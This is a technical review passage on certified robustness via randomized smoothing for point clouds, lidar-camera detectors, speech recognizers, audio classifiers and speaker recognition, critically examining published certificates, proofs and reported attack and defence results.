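The method adapts *DeformRS* from images to point clouds. For rotations, it draws the angle uniformly from −λ to λ, which gives a certified radius of λ(p_A − p_B). If λ is 180 degrees, the random angle covers the full circle, so rotating the input beforehand does not change the distribution of rotated inputs. The smoothed model then gives the same answer for every rotation about that axis, even where the formula certifies only a smaller range of angles.

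For each object, Pérez and colleagues tried up to 18 noise levels and kept the largest radius. This makes their results somewhat optimistic. Each noise level defines a different smoothed model, and no one model is guaranteed to reach the reported accuracy. The chance of a false certificate also grows, from 0.1% for one noise level to as much as 1.8% for the best of 18.

The 3DeformRS paper reports that its method is up to 20 times as fast as 3DCertify. The comparison used clouds of 64 points on a CPU, where 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for rotations of 1 degree and 89,000 seconds for 10 degrees. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds per noise level, whatever the angle. The factor of 20 assumes a search over 100 noise levels, and with 18 it would be above 100. A GPU made 3DeformRS another five times as fast, while the 3DCertify software could not use one. These times are for certification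 only, and smoothing still makes predictions slower.

Pérez and colleagues also applied the method to four networks and ten kinds of deformation, on ModelNet40 and on scans of real objects. They state that certifying the parameter is equivalent to certifying the input. This is true only for additive transformations, because the certificate, like that of *DeformRS*, assumes a single deformation of the clean input. Tapering twice is not equivalent to a single taper, and the same problem affects rotations about two or three axes and the general linear transformations in their tests. The certificate does cover an attacked input for rotation about one axis, shearing, twisting, shifting the whole cloud and independent noise on the points.

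Training strongly affected the results. The PointNet model for ModelNet40 had been trained on rotations about the vertical axis, and its average certified radius was 2.64 radians, or about 151 degrees. CurveNet, which had not been trained on these rotations, averaged 0.76 radians. Chu and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they trained both networks on the transformation to be certified. On the scans of real objects, PointNet also lacked this training, and its average radius was only 0.30 radians. PointNet's robustness to vertical-axis rotations on ModelNet40 did not carry over to rotations that could combine two axes, for which its average fell to 0.31 radians, the lowest of the four networks.

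In further experiments, training two of the networks on deformed clouds increased the certified accuracy for those deformations and changed ordinary accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Training on twists also helped against rotations. For these attacks, robust training reduces accuracy far less than it does when the noise moves every point independently.

### Rotations and part labels

In part segmentation, rotating an object should leave the label of every point unchanged. Chu and colleagues tested this on ShapeNet objects with 64 points and compared the share of all points certified with the correct label:

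| Transformation | Range | TPC | 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the vertical | ±5° | 87.8% | 85.7% |
| Rotation about the vertical | ±10° | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Rotation about the vertical | ±180° | 70.8% | – |
| Shear | up to 0.2 | 86.1% | – |
| Twist | ±180° | 74.5% | – |

The two methods perform about equally well where both have results. Chu and colleagues mention no correction for testing 64 points at once. If each point has a failure probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate in a cloud could be as high as 6.4%. 3DCertify does not have this problem. It certified 95.5% of the correctly labelled points on 1,024-point clouds at ±5 degrees.

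SegCertify does correct for multiple tests, and Fischer and colleagues had already tried it with random rotations in 2021. They used 2,048-point ShapeNet clouds with surface normals and rotated the normals along with the points. The noise applied to three rotation angles, the threshold τ was 0.75 and each certificate used 1,000 copies:

| Noise on each angle | Certified radius | Accuracy | Abstention |
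|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 radians (7.2°) | 0.085 radians (4.8°) | 0.69 | 16% |
| 0.25 radians (14.3°) | 0.17 radians (9.7°) | 0.61 | 26% |

The base model's accuracy was 0.77. It had trained on point clouds with noisy coordinates but not on rotated ones, so these results probably understate what the method can achieve.

Fischer and colleagues state the radius as a limit on the square root of the sum of the three squared angles. But the angles of rotations about different axes do not simply add, so the theorem does not support a guarantee for all three-dimensional rotations. If the random rotation consists of three turns in sequence, an attacker's angle adds exactly to a random angle only when the attacker rotates about the axis of the first turn. Chu and colleagues likewise describe this certificate as covering rotations about a fixed axis. Treating the angles as additive causes only a small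 error when they are a few degrees, but a proof has to bound that error.

### Detectors with a camera and a lidar scanner

Lidar, the laser scanning used on many self-driving cars, records only the surfaces that face the scanner. If a car ahead turns by 20 degrees, some of its surfaces disappear from view and others appear, so the new scan is not a rotated copy of the old one. The experiments on ModelNet40 omit this effect because their points come from all sides of a computer-designed object.

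*COMMIT* (2024) extends smoothing to detectors that combine camera images with lidar scans. It certifies whether the detector still finds a vehicle, and how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, when the vehicle rotates or shifts in a simulated driving scene. Like the grid methods for images and tapering, it adds noise to the inputs and checks many versions of the scene across the range of movement.

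The two sensors need different amounts of noise, since one measures brightness and the other distance. Suppose that, between a scene on the grid and any scene near it, the image changes by a norm of at most M₁ and the scan by at most M₂. If the noise levels are σ₁ and σ₂, a majority vote is safe when

(M₁/σ₁)² + (M₂/σ₂)² < (Φ⁻¹(p_A))².

If the image term M₁/σ₁ is 0.8 and the scan term M₂/σ₂ is 0.6, a detector using only the camera would need 79% of the votes, one using only the scanner would need 73%, and one using both would need 84%. For the edges of a box, median smoothing uses the combined value of 1.0 in place of ε/σ, so the bounds are the 16th and 84th percentiles. A detector with both sensors must therefore give steadier outputs under noise to get the same certificate. This may be possible if each sensor supplies information that the other has lost to noise, and *COMMIT* reports stronger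 certificates for some combined models than for models with a single sensor.

The distances M₁ and M₂ are also harder to bound than for tapering. When a car turns, a laser beam that hit the edge of its bumper may now miss it and hit a wall several metres behind. Even a tiny turn can therefore make the measured point jump, and a pixel at the same edge may change from the car's colour to the wall's. A formula for how fast the points of a rigid object move does not cover such jumps. The proof needs a bound on changes across the whole scene between one grid position and the next, and the certificate may not hold if that bound is wrong.

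## Speech recognition and outputs that are sentences

A speech recognizer turns a recording into text. At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, ten seconds of speech is a list of 160,000 numbers, and an attacker can change them slightly, as with the pixels of a photograph. In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that such a perturbation could make a recognizer return any sentence they chose, while a listener still heard the original words.

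Word error rate (WER) is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions between a transcript and the correct one, divided by the number of words in the correct one. Researchers usually state the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the speech with the perturbation in decibels. Each 20 dB increase in SNR makes the perturbation's amplitude ten times smaller relative to the speech.

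The majority vote fails for sentences. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, report that 100 noisy runs typically produce 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models. If a recognizer gets 16% of words wrong under noise and the errors are independent, it transcribes a 20-word sentence correctly in only about 3% of runs.

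SegCertify avoids the same difficulty by voting on each pixel separately, which works because a pixel keeps its position from run to run. But if one run misses a word in a transcript, every later word moves forward by one position, just as a missed bicycle shifts the remaining boxes in a detector's list.

### Earlier defences without a vote

*Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise* (Mendes and Hogan, 2020) adds noise where an attacker is most likely to hide a perturbation. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible if they fall below a level called the masking threshold, and some attacks keep their perturbation under this threshold. The defence computes the threshold for each short stretch of the recording and each frequency, then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to it.

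Mendes and Hogan tested the defence on LibriSpeech, a large collection of read English speech. Under one attack, the defended recognizer's word error rate was 19%, compared with 3% without an attack. Simply rounding the sound samples gave 10% under attack and 5% without. The attacker in these tests did not know about the defence, and Mendes and Hogan left attacks adapted to it for future work.

They also argued that certificates based on an ℓ2 norm are poorly suited to inaudible attacks, because these attacks make large changes in the few places where nobody can hear them. Their own noise has no certificate because its level depends on the received recording, so an attack changes the noise as well as the speech. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires the same noise before and after the attack.

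Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 and ran the recognizer once, without a vote. For Espresso, a transformer-based recognizer, the noise raised the WER from 4.4% to 11.9% when there was no attack, and training with noise reduced it to 5.6%. A seven-step attack that could change each sample by up to 0.01 raised the WER to 22.6% without the defence and to 15.9% with both noise training and added noise. The defence did little for Espresso against a stronger attack that aimed at a particular sentence, as the transcripts still had a WER of only 26% when compared with the attacker's sentence.

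They also tried a vocoder, a second network that rebuilds the waveform from a compressed description of the sound. On DeepSpeech2, an older recognizer, the vocoder combined with noise training limited the WER under the same targeted attack to 37%. When the attacker could also compute gradients through the vocoder, the WER rose to 98%, although the recognizer still did not output the target sentence. They did not similarly adapt their attacks to the random noise, which Olivier and Raj criticize.

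### Recognizers that tolerate noise

Olivier and Raj used noise levels of σ = 0.01 and 0.02. One passage of their paper gives 0.1 and 0.2, but the tables and the stated loudness of the noise fit the smaller values. At σ = 0.02, the noise is a loud hiss, only 7 to 11 dB quieter than the speech. DeepSpeech2's word error rate on LibriSpeech is 9.7% on clean recordings, 27% at σ = 0.01 and 63% at σ = 0.02.

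Their most effective remedy is to take a recognizer trained on clean speech and train it for one more pass through the data with added noise. This lowers the word error rate at σ = 0.02 from 63% to 16%.

When retraining is not an option, speech enhancement can clean each noisy copy before recognition. One filter estimates how strong the speech is relative to the noise and suppresses the parts where noise dominates. It lowered the word error rate from 63% to 33%. A neural enhancement model did worse, probably because it was trained on everyday noise instead of Gaussian noise. Adding the filter to a recognizer already trained on noisy audio did not improve the results further.

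Speech enhancement, like image denoising, does not invalidate a certificate, but it can still be vulnerable in practice. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports attacks that make a neural denoiser's output less intelligible than its noisy input. Gaussian noise gave some protection in the same tests, but only at levels that also harmed the denoiser's ordinary performance.

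### Voting word by word

Olivier and Raj combine the noisy transcripts with ROVER (Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction), which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to merge the outputs of different recognizers. ROVER starts with one transcript and aligns the others to it one at a time, using the fewest possible insertions, deletions and substitutions. It also uses the timing of each word in the recording to align them. ROVER then picks the most frequent candidate at each position, which can be "no word".

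Suppose that someone says "turn the lights off in the kitchen" and three noisy runs produce these transcripts:

| Position | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn | turn | turn | turn |
| 2 | the | (no word) | the | the |
| 3 | light | lights | lights | lights |
| 4 | off | off | of | off |
| 5 | in | in | in | in |
| 6 | the | the | a | the |
| 7 | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |

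The three transcripts all differ and all contain errors, but the vote recovers the correct sentence. Without the alignment, every word in run 2 from "lights" onwards would be one position too early. Positions 3, 4 and 6 would then each have three different words and no majority.

Olivier and Raj compared the voting methods on the LibriSpeech clean test set, without an attack. These are the word error rates of DeepSpeech2 from 2021:

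| Method | Noisy runs | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1 | 27% | 63% |
| Majority of whole sentences | 100 | 27% | 69% |
| Average of character scores | 100 | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER | 16 | 20% | 50% |
| Enhancement | 1 | 17% | 33% |
| Enhancement and ROVER | 16 | 14% | 26% |
| Noise training | 1 | 11% | 16% |
| Noise training and ROVER | 16 | 9% | 12% |

Voting on whole sentences is no better than a single run, and at σ = 0.02 it is worse. Very short transcripts may be the most likely to repeat across runs, which would let them win the vote. Averaging the network's character scores before turning them into text helps only slightly. An attacker can also exploit the averaging, because a few runs with extremely high scores can dominate the result.

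Noise training lowers the WER far more than voting with ROVER does. At σ = 0.02, noise training alone lowers it by 47 points and ROVER alone by 13. Adding ROVER to the noise-trained model lowers the WER by another four points. Using 32 runs instead of 16 did not change the WER with ROVER, and ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of transcripts.

### Attacks adapted to the noise

An attacker usually computes a gradient, the direction in which a change to the recording increases the recognizer's error fastest. If the defence adds random noise, the gradient varies from run to run, and an attack may fail only because of this variation. Olivier and Raj therefore average the gradient over 16 noisy runs at each step of their attack. The enhancement filter has no usable gradient, so the attack computes the gradient as if the filter left the sound unchanged.

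For the noise-trained model at σ = 0.02, averaging modestly raised the WER under a 35 dB attack, from 29% to 34%. Neither adaptation accounts for the ROVER vote, so the attack targets a typical noisy run instead. This is a reasonable substitute because an error that most runs share also wins the vote.

Their untargeted attack takes 50 steps and tries to make the transcript as wrong as possible. These are the word error rates on the first 100 test recordings, with σ = 0.02 for the defended models:

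| DeepSpeech2 | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise in training only | 13% | 46% | 63% | 83% | 100% |
| Noise in training and use, one run | 19% | 35% | 46% | 64% | 77% |
| The same with ROVER over 16 runs | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% |

ROVER mainly corrects the errors that the noise causes on ordinary speech. It hardly lowers the WER under attack, where the attacker's errors tend to recur in many runs. More noise does not help much under attack either. At σ = 0.01, the full defence had a WER of 31% at 35 dB and 59% at 25 dB, almost the same as at σ = 0.02.

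For targeted attacks, Olivier and Raj used Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the recognizer return a chosen sentence. The attack needed an SNR of 27 dB against undefended DeepSpeech2. It needed 14 dB at σ = 0.01 and 8 dB at σ = 0.02 against the noise-trained model with ROVER. The perturbation at 8 dB is about nine times as large as the one that worked against the undefended model, and a listener would clearly hear it. But the attack still succeeded, with a WER of 100% relative to the spoken words and only 6% relative to the attacker's sentence.

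Olivier and Raj regard perturbations above 20 to 25 dB as hard to hear, and conclude that their strongest defence withstands all inaudible attacks. This fits the targeted results but not the untargeted ones, where a perturbation at 25 dB still makes 60% of the words wrong.

### A guarantee for single transcripts

These results show how two attacks performed, and a better attack might do more damage. Olivier and Raj also prove a guarantee that holds for every attack, using a yes-or-no question as median smoothing does. They choose a sentence s and a tolerance k, and ask whether the WER between a noisy transcript and s is below k. Their Proposition 1 states that if

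P(WER(f(x + ε), s) < k) ≥ p, with p above one half,

then the same probability on the attacked recording x + δ is still above one half for every δ with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

To compute a certificate, they propose to take the ROVER transcript as s and count how many new noisy transcripts are within k of it. But the proposition is about single noisy transcripts, not the ROVER transcript of the attacked recording. Suppose that s has ten words and k is 25%. After an attack, 51% of the transcripts might each have two wrong words, at positions that vary from run to run, while the other 49% all agree on a ten-word sentence chosen by the attacker. More than half of the transcripts are still within the tolerance, so the proposition holds. But at each position the correct word gets about 41% of the votes and the attacker's word gets 49%, so ROVER returns the attacker's sentence.

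Olivier and Raj say such guarantees are very hard to compute in practice, because informative ones need tens of thousands of runs per sentence. They report no certified results. A weaker guarantee needs fewer runs. If 930 of 1,000 noisy transcripts are within the tolerance, the lower bound on p is about 0.9 at a failure probability of 0.001.

The greater obstacle is that the certified radius is small. If a ten-second recording at 16 kHz has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, its ℓ2 norm is 0.05 times the square root of 160,000, or 20. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.02 × 1.28, or about 0.026. A perturbation of that norm gives an SNR of 58 dB and is about 30 dB quieter than the targeted attack on the undefended model, which has a norm of about 0.89.

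More runs cannot close this gap. Even if 100,000 transcripts all fell within the tolerance, the radius would be 0.076, or 48 dB. Covering a perturbation at 27 dB with p = 0.9 would take noise with σ = 0.70. That is 14 times the amplitude of the speech, and no recognizer could be expected to transcribe the words through it.

### Center smoothing and edit distance

*Center Smoothing*, by Kumar and Goldstein (2021), offers a guarantee for the output itself. It needs only a way to measure the distance between outputs, such as the number of words in which two transcripts differ. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. A few wildly wrong transcripts lie outside this ball and do not affect its centre.

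To certify a radius ε, the method finds a distance r such that slightly more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of the clean recording's noisy outputs lie within r of the centre. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, more than half of the outputs still lie within r of that centre after any attack smaller than ε, so the smallest ball that holds half of the attacked outputs has a radius of at most r. This ball and the ball of radius r around the old centre must share at least one output, because together they hold more than 100% of the attacked outputs. Both centres are within r of that shared output, so the attack moves the smoothed output by at most 2r.

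Finding the exact centre can be very hard. Kumar and Goldstein instead pick the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee to 3r. By default they use 10,000 noisy copies to find the centre and a million to compute the certificate, with an overall failure probability of 1%.

Their experiments cover images and boxes, but no speech or text. In one, they certified a face detector's bounding box. With ε = 2σ and radii up to 0.5, the median guarantee over 50 test pictures was an IoU of at least 0.8 between the boxes with and without an attack. This smoothing certificate for a detector came after median smoothing, but it covers a single box rather than a list of detections.

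Edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one transcript into another, would fit the method. It is the same in both directions, and going through a third transcript never takes fewer edits than going directly. Word error rate (WER) fits less well because it depends on which transcript is the reference. If one transcript has five words and another has the same five plus five more, the WER is 100% when the shorter one is the reference and 50% when the longer one is.

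The resulting guarantee would probably be weak at today's noise levels. For a 25-word sentence, with σ = 0.02 and the radius of 0.026 from the example above, about 92% of the noisy transcripts must lie within r of the centre once Kumar and Goldstein's safety margin is included. The noise-trained DeepSpeech2 averages four errors in 25 words, so r might be six. Center smoothing would then guarantee only that a perturbation at 58 dB changes at most 18 of the 25 words. Olivier and Raj noted that the two methods are closely related and left open whether center smoothing would give a tighter bound for speech.

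### Smoothing Whisper

OpenAI's recognizer Whisper, released in 2022, handles ordinary noise much better than earlier systems because of its large and varied training data. When the noise is as loud as the speech, its largest version has a WER of 33%, compared with 89% for a transformer trained only on LibriSpeech. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that this tolerance did not protect it from attacks. They then tried randomized smoothing on a small version with 74 million parameters, without retraining it:

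| Noise added by the defence | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

At σ = 0.02, Whisper without retraining has a lower WER on unattacked speech than DeepSpeech2 with noise training and ROVER, although the test recordings differ. Increasing σ to 0.03 worsened the results in every column. Olivier and Raj did not compute a certificate. They also do not state whether they averaged the attack's gradients over the noise, as they had in 2021, so the figures under attack may be too favourable.

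No certificate for the transcripts of Whisper or a comparable recognizer appears to have been published by October 2026. Related work certifies easier parts of the problem, such as language detection. The multilingual versions of Whisper detect the language first. Olivier and Raj used small perturbations (45 dB) to make Whisper detect the wrong language, which raised the WER for Armenian and Lithuanian above 100%. A language detector chooses from a fixed list, so ordinary randomized smoothing could certify its choice. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) instead bounds how fast the detector's scores can change. Its radius applies to the features that the recognizer computes from the sound. The paper treats radii for the sound itself only as conservative diagnostics, because the available bounds on a deep encoder can be very pessimistic.

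*STR-Cert* (2024) certifies the whole character sequence recognized in a picture, without smoothing. Like DeepSpeech2, the text recognizer predicts a character or a blank for each narrow slice of the input and then merges repeated characters. A slice on the border between "c" and "a" may switch from one to the other without changing the word "cat". The method determines which characters each slice could produce under attack and checks that every combination still gives the same text.

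### Voting on meaning

Two transcripts can differ in wording and still have the same meaning. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to restore the majority vote for models that answer questions about pictures. A second language model, called an oracle, sorts the answers into classes, which may be "harmful" and "harmless", the possible actions of a robot, or groups of answers with the same meaning. The noise affects only the picture, but the same approach could suit a voice assistant, where "lights off" and "turn the lights off" trigger the same command.

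The oracle can make mistakes. If it errs at the same rate e for both of two classes, and at least a share q of its labels belong to the leading class, then that class's true share is at least

(q − e)/(1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, this gives 0.94. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe lower bound whenever e is below one half. This conclusion depends on the oracle mislabeling harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. Suppose 80% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but labels a tenth of the harmful ones harmless, which is the more dangerous kind of error in content moderation. It then labels 82% of the answers harmless, which overstates the true share.

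Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, apply a similar idea to a system that listens and speaks at the same time. A language model sorts the spoken responses into nine kinds of intent, and the certificate covers the intent but not the wording. The system first converts the sound into numbers, and they add the noise to these, so the radius applies to the numbers and not to the sound. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) stresses that these are different guarantees.

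With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies, they certified 47.0% of responses at a radius of 0.5. They converted the radius into a change in the sound by estimating how strongly the first stage of the system amplifies small perturbations, and they acknowledge that this conversion is not a proof. By this estimate, the largest radius corresponds to a perturbation about 26 dB below the limit of audibility. Their attacks range from 20 dB below that limit up to the limit, so the certificate covers none of them.

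Shamsaie and Modarressi got their much better result under attack from a different version of the system, which uses noise only in training and has no certificate. It reduced the success rate of attacks that force a chosen response from 91.7% to 8.3%. They also write that Olivier and Raj certified transcripts in 2021, but the 2021 paper proves that certification is possible and reports only measured error rates.

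## Keyword spotting, speaker recognition and what a radius means for sound

Recognizing a few fixed voice commands is easier than transcribing speech. The system picks one answer from a short list, so smoothing can take a vote over noisy runs, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly. The same is true of systems that recognize a barking dog, identify a speaker or detect a synthetic voice. The radius is harder to interpret, because audio software usually adjusts the volume of a recording and converts it into other quantities before a network classifies it, and the radius is in the units of whichever quantity receives the noise.

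### Where to add the noise

Many audio classifiers first turn the waveform (a list of sound samples) into log-mel features. They cut the sound into short overlapping frames, measure each frame's energy in several dozen frequency bands, and take the logarithm of each energy. With 64 bands and a new frame every hundredth of a second, one second of sound gives about 6,400 features.

*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* compares adding noise to the waveform, adding noise to the log-mel features, and adding noise to the waveform and then clipping or rescaling the result.

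If the noise is added to the waveform, the certificate covers every change to the samples with an ℓ2 norm below R, and the base model includes the conversion into features. If the noise is added to the features, the certificate covers changes to the features instead. Neither guarantee implies the other. Flipping the sign of every sample leaves the log-mel features unchanged, so a feature certificate covers it, although the change has twice the ℓ2 norm of the recording. Conversely, a faint hiss in a silent passage may raise the energy in one band a hundredfold, which changes a single feature by 4.6, while the largest radius in the paper's experiments is about 0.064. The logarithm is so steep near silence that no useful general formula converts one radius into the other.

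Clipping limits sample values to a fixed range, here −1 to 1. If the software clips each copy after adding the noise, the certificate still covers the same set of waveform changes, but the base model now includes the clipping. The certificate therefore applies only if the deployed system also clips. The paper derives this correctly, but its discussion of the results contradicts the derivation by treating clipping as if it changed which waveform changes the certificate covers.

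### Radii set by the number of votes

The experiments used Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words, with 12 classes and 5,074 test clips, and ESC-50, a dataset of environmental sounds. The software cropped or padded the clips to one second for the words and five seconds for the other sounds, and scaled each to a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 1. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001. These are the results with noise on the waveform, where certified accuracy counts every correctly classified clip with a radius above zero:

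| σ | Median radius | Keywords, certified | Keywords, SNR | Other sounds, certified | Other sounds, SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.0080 | 92.25% | 84.0 dB | 68.70% | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.0160 | 92.55% | 78.0 dB | 68.53% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.0320 | 92.65% | 71.9 dB | 68.17% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.0640 | 92.10% | 65.9 dB | 65.53% | 72.9 dB |

Every median radius equals 3.198σ, the largest radius that 10,000 noisy runs can certify. This means all the runs agreed for at least half of the certified clips, so the median reflects the sample count and the noise level more than the model's robustness. Keyword accuracy hardly changes from row to row because the noise is faint, 34 dB quieter than the sound even at σ = 0.02. The experiments don't include noise loud enough to be difficult for the keyword model.

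The SNR columns express each median radius relative to the sound. The paper attributes the difference between the two datasets to different waveform energies, but with every clip scaled to the same amplitude, the energies differ only because the clips differ in length. One second at 16,000 samples per second and RMS 1 has an ℓ2 norm of √16,000, or 126.5. Dividing that by the radius of 0.007996 gives 84.0 dB. Five seconds have a norm of 282.8, which gives 91.0 dB. The longer clip looks 7 dB worse because the same radius is spread over five times as many samples.

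At the loudest setting, the certified perturbation is 66 dB quieter than the spoken word, or about a two-thousandth of its amplitude. In a 16-bit recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, spreading this perturbation evenly would change each sample by less than one step. Olivier and Raj considered perturbations hard to hear at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) above 20 to 25 dB, so an attacker could make a change a hundred times as large as the certified one without a listener noticing. Certifying perturbations at an SNR of 25 dB would require a radius of 7.1. Even with unanimous votes, that radius requires σ = 2.2, noise more than twice as strong as the speech.

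### Log-mel features and clipping

At σ = 0.02, smoothing the log-mel features certified 68.42% of the environmental sounds, compared with 65.53% for smoothing the waveform. For keywords, smoothing the waveform did better, with 92.10% compared with 91.59%. The gap on environmental sounds is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, so it may be due to chance. The same σ also doesn't represent the same amount of noise in features and waveforms. If the features are natural logarithms, noise of 0.02 changes an energy by about 2%, or less than a tenth of a decibel.

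Clipping had a larger effect. At σ = 0.0025 it lowered certified accuracy from 92.25% to 80.05% on keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% on environmental sounds. The paper also reports the distance between the classifier's input and the clean waveform, divided by the norm of the added noise. This ratio was 272 for keywords and 231 for environmental sounds with clipping, and about 351 for both when the software rescaled each noisy copy by its peak.

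Clipping cannot magnify the noise, because cutting off two values at the same limit never moves them further apart. The noise therefore accounts for at most 1 of the 272, and the rest comes from clipping the sound itself. At RMS 1, the louder parts of a recording go well beyond ±1, and clipping cuts them off even without noise. The norm of the resulting change is about 68% of the norm of the whole recording, which is probably why the classifier makes more mistakes.

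The ratio for peak rescaling has a similar cause. The paper's formula scales the noisy copy to the peak of the clean one, which could produce a ratio of at most about 5 with such faint noise. The ratio of 351 fits software that scales every clip down to a peak of 1, roughly an eighth of its original amplitude. The warning about processing after the noise is added is sound, but the size of the effect depends on combining an RMS amplitude of 1 with limits of ±1. Rescaling to the original RMS amplitude gave a ratio of almost exactly 1.

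### Spoken digits under heavy noise

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, had already certified spoken digits from Speech Commands under far heavier noise. They followed the method of Carlini and colleagues, with a diffusion model for waveforms that denoises each copy in one step. With 100,000 copies per certificate, they reported these certified accuracies:

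| Base model | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 30% | 21% | 12% | 4% | 3% |
| Trained with noise | 0.5 | 49% | 39% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
| With denoiser | 0.5 | 45% | 40% | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| Trained with noise | 1.0 | 18% | 15% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| With denoiser | 1.0 | 27% | 22% | 16% | 12% | 8% |

The denoiser helps most at large radii and under the heavier noise, where training with noise works badly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training may not converge when the noise is that strong.

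A radius of 0.5 is about eight times the largest median radius for keywords in the 2026 experiments, but the difference is much greater relative to the speech. If a one-second digit recording has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, its norm is 6.3, and a perturbation of 0.5 has an SNR of 22 dB. Relative to the speech, that perturbation is about 160 times as strong as one at 66 dB. Comparing the radii without knowing the volume of the recordings misses most of this difference. The digit certificates therefore cover perturbations a listener might hear, though for only about a third of the digits.

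Wu and colleagues also attacked their system with an ℓ2 budget of 0.253, enough to change each of the 16,000 samples by 0.002. Accuracy fell to 0% for an undefended classifier and 84% for one with the diffusion defence. Certified accuracy at almost the same radius is only 40%. Much of the gap comes from the noise that the certificate requires. At that noise level, the smoothed model with the denoiser labels only 45% of digits correctly at radius 0, while the defence in the attack test used much less noise and reached 97% without an attack.

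### Matching a voice to enrolled speakers

In speaker recognition, unlike keyword spotting, the list of possible answers changes. A bank can't retrain its network for every new customer. Instead, the network is trained to turn each recording into an embedding, a vector of a few hundred numbers scaled to length 1, so that recordings of the same person are close together. To enrol someone, the system averages the embeddings of a few of their recordings into a reference point called a centroid. It then assigns a new recording to the person with the nearest centroid.

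*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks...* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) combined randomized smoothing with a vocoder as an empirical defence for speaker recognition, and tested it against attacks that took the defence into account. Accuracy averaged 93%, compared with 52% for the undefended system. These averages depend on the mix of attacks, since the undefended system already withstood some weak ones. Against iterative attacks that could change each sample by more than 0.001, the gain exceeded 90 percentage points.

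Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025), in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, derived what they believe to be the first certificates for speaker recognition. Their smoothed model averages the embeddings of many noisy copies into a vector g(x) and returns the nearest centroid. Let c₁ be that centroid and c₂ the second nearest. They compute

φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖),

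where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, and certify a radius of σΦ⁻¹(φ). At the midpoint between the two centroids φ is one half and the radius is zero. Since φ is the average of a number between 0 and 1, a perturbation can lower it no faster than it lowers a share of votes.

The formula limits the radius even for a perfectly stable network. If the network maps every noisy copy exactly to c₁, φ equals ½ + ‖c₁ − c₂‖/4. This gives a radius of 1.05σ for two voices whose centroids are at right angles and 0.67σ for similar voices whose centroids are 60 degrees apart. A majority vote in which all 100,000 copies agreed would give 3.81σ.

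The theorem also has a gap, because the second-nearest centroid is not always the easiest one for an attacker to reach. Suppose all the vectors lie in a plane, with c₁ at 0 degrees, two rival centroids at 30 and −60 degrees, and g(x) at −10 degrees. The rival at 30 degrees is the second nearest, but its boundary with c₁ is at 15 degrees, which is 25 degrees from g(x). The other rival's boundary with c₁ is at −30 degrees, which is 20 degrees from g(x). A valid certificate would compute the radius for every rival and use the smallest.

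Korzh and colleagues tested two networks, ECAPA-TDNN and Pyannote, on VoxCeleb, a large collection of celebrity speech. By default they enrolled 1,118 speakers with five recordings each, and classified three-second recordings of 118 speakers using σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies of each. Without smoothing, ECAPA-TDNN was 95.0% accurate and Pyannote 88.3%. Certified accuracy was slightly higher than with an earlier method for embeddings, but the radii were only a few thousandths. If a three-second recording has an RMS amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation with a norm of 0.004 is 69 dB quieter than the speech. Both the smoothed and the original network withstood much larger perturbations in the attack tests, though Korzh and colleagues note that stronger attacks exist.

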